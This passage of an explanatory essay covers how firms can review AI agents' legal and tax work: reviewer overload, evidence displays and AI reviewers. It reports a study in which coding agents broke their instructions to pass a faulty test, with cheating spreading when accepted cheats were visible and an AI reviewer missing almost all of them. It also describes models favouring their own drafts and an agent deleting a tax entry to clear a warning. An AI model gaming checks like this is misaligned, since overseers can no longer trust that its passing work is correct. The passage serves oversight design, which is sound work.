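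Telling people to check an AI tool's work is not enough to ensure that they catch its errors. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. He argues that such policies don't help much unless people know how often a tool fails at a given task and which of its errors they are likely to miss. He writes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how easy the failures are to catch.

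Reviewers can also make correct work worse, so a firm shouldn't assume that every correction is right. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. In a 2025 test by Vals AI, lawyers answered legal research questions with 69% accuracy, while the AI products scored between 78% and 81%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. A lawyer who would have done worse alone can still improve the AI's answer, because checking an answer against its source is easier than researching it from scratch.

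In the tax example, the reviewers see 230 returns that are already right. If they introduce errors into 2% of these, they add about five errors to the 44. A test that uses only planted errors can't detect this problem, so a test of reviewers should also include returns that the firm knows are correct.

### Too many approval requests

A policy gate that holds actions for approval takes time from the people who also review the returns. A partner with ten hours for review can spend two minutes on each of 300 returns, but only 36 seconds on each of 1,000. Liu and colleagues found several court cases in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking AI-generated citations carefully.

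Rare errors make the problem worse. If one request in 200 is wrong, a partner who approves everything without looking will be right 99.5% of the time and will rarely get feedback that she should slow down. Williams notes that a high rate of acceptance on first review may mean either that the AI tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient.

A firm can use planted errors to find out how many requests its reviewers can handle before they start missing errors. It can also cut the number of requests by letting software decide whatever it can. For example, if the gate has already looked up a client's signature on Form 8879, the partner doesn't need to confirm it. She still has to decide whether an operation was cosmetic, and she will probably do that better if she has fewer other questions to answer.

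A very short approval time is a useful warning sign. If a partner approves a 60-page return in four seconds, she hasn't read it. A long approval time proves much less, since she may have left the return open while doing something else.

### What the reviewer sees

Showing reviewers an agent's explanation can make them less likely to catch its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were answering general factual questions, not reviewing professional work.

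For the medical deduction, a display could therefore put the clinic's bill and the relevant part of section 213 next to the $3,000 figure. The agent's note could appear further down or stay hidden until the partner asks for it. The software should take the text of both the bill and the statute from the stored documents, not from the agent.

Another approach is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. A partner is unlikely to accept this for every line of a tax return, but might for a few important judgments, such as whether to treat a worker as an employee or a contractor.

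Displays can also reveal some omissions. The software could list every document the client sent and the line of the return where the agent used it. A pharmacy receipt with no line beside it would stand out, as would a deduction that appeared last year but not this year. This wouldn't help with a receipt the client never sent or a court decision the agent never found.

### AI reviewers

A second AI system can check far more work than a person can, but it may share the weaknesses of the first. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Earlier research, including *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found this kind of bias in simpler tasks such as summarising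 articles.

Epoch's tasks were not legal or tax work, but a model that prepares a return and then compares its draft with an accountant's corrected version may still favour the draft. A model from another developer is a safer reviewer, though two models can still make the same mistake. Asking the reviewer to check each figure against the documents, rather than to pick the better version, also helps.

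A reviewer can also catch bad work without stopping it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. The share of agents that cheated rose from 7% when they worked alone to 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

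Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The shared record labelled nearly all of these cheats as rejected, but the rejected code still showed agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that saw these cheats, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

A tax firm might reject a return because the agent deleted an entry to clear a warning. If other agents can read that return, they may learn to do the same. The firm could store rejected work where agents can't read it and start a new session for each client. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with no examples to copy.

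The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated under the ordinary instructions, but 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence was added to tell them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A firm that tells its agents it will accept any tax return that triggers no warnings may be encouraging cheating in the same way.

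These results may not carry over to tax work. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate flaw, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's reviewer was nevertheless very good at spotting cheats, and AI reviewers are cheap enough to run on every return, so there is a reasonable case for using them as a first screen. RAND, a research institute, found that AI graders sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. In a report on student essays, researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) suggest using AI as a "second pair of eyes". If its mark differed greatly from a person's, the essay would get another look. They consider AI too shallow and inconsistent to grade undergraduate work by itself.

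Suppose the tax firm runs an AI reviewer on the 700 returns that its policy doesn't send to a person. The AI flags 100 of them, including 20 of the 30 with errors. Human reviewers check those 100 and catch 80% of the 20 errors, or 16, which cuts the firm's remaining errors from 44 to 28. Checking 100 of the 700 at random would have caught only three or four. These figures are invented, and the gain depends on how accurate the AI reviewer is. Automated citation checkers, for example, still miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

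The firm gets this benefit only if it uses the screen to add to the returns that people review. If it also used the screen to excuse returns from review, any error that both the agent and the screen missed would go straight to the client. A lawyer or tax preparer who relied on the screen's approval alone would still have a duty to supervise the work. The firm should keep checking a random sample of the returns that the screen passes, so that it notices if the screen starts to miss errors.
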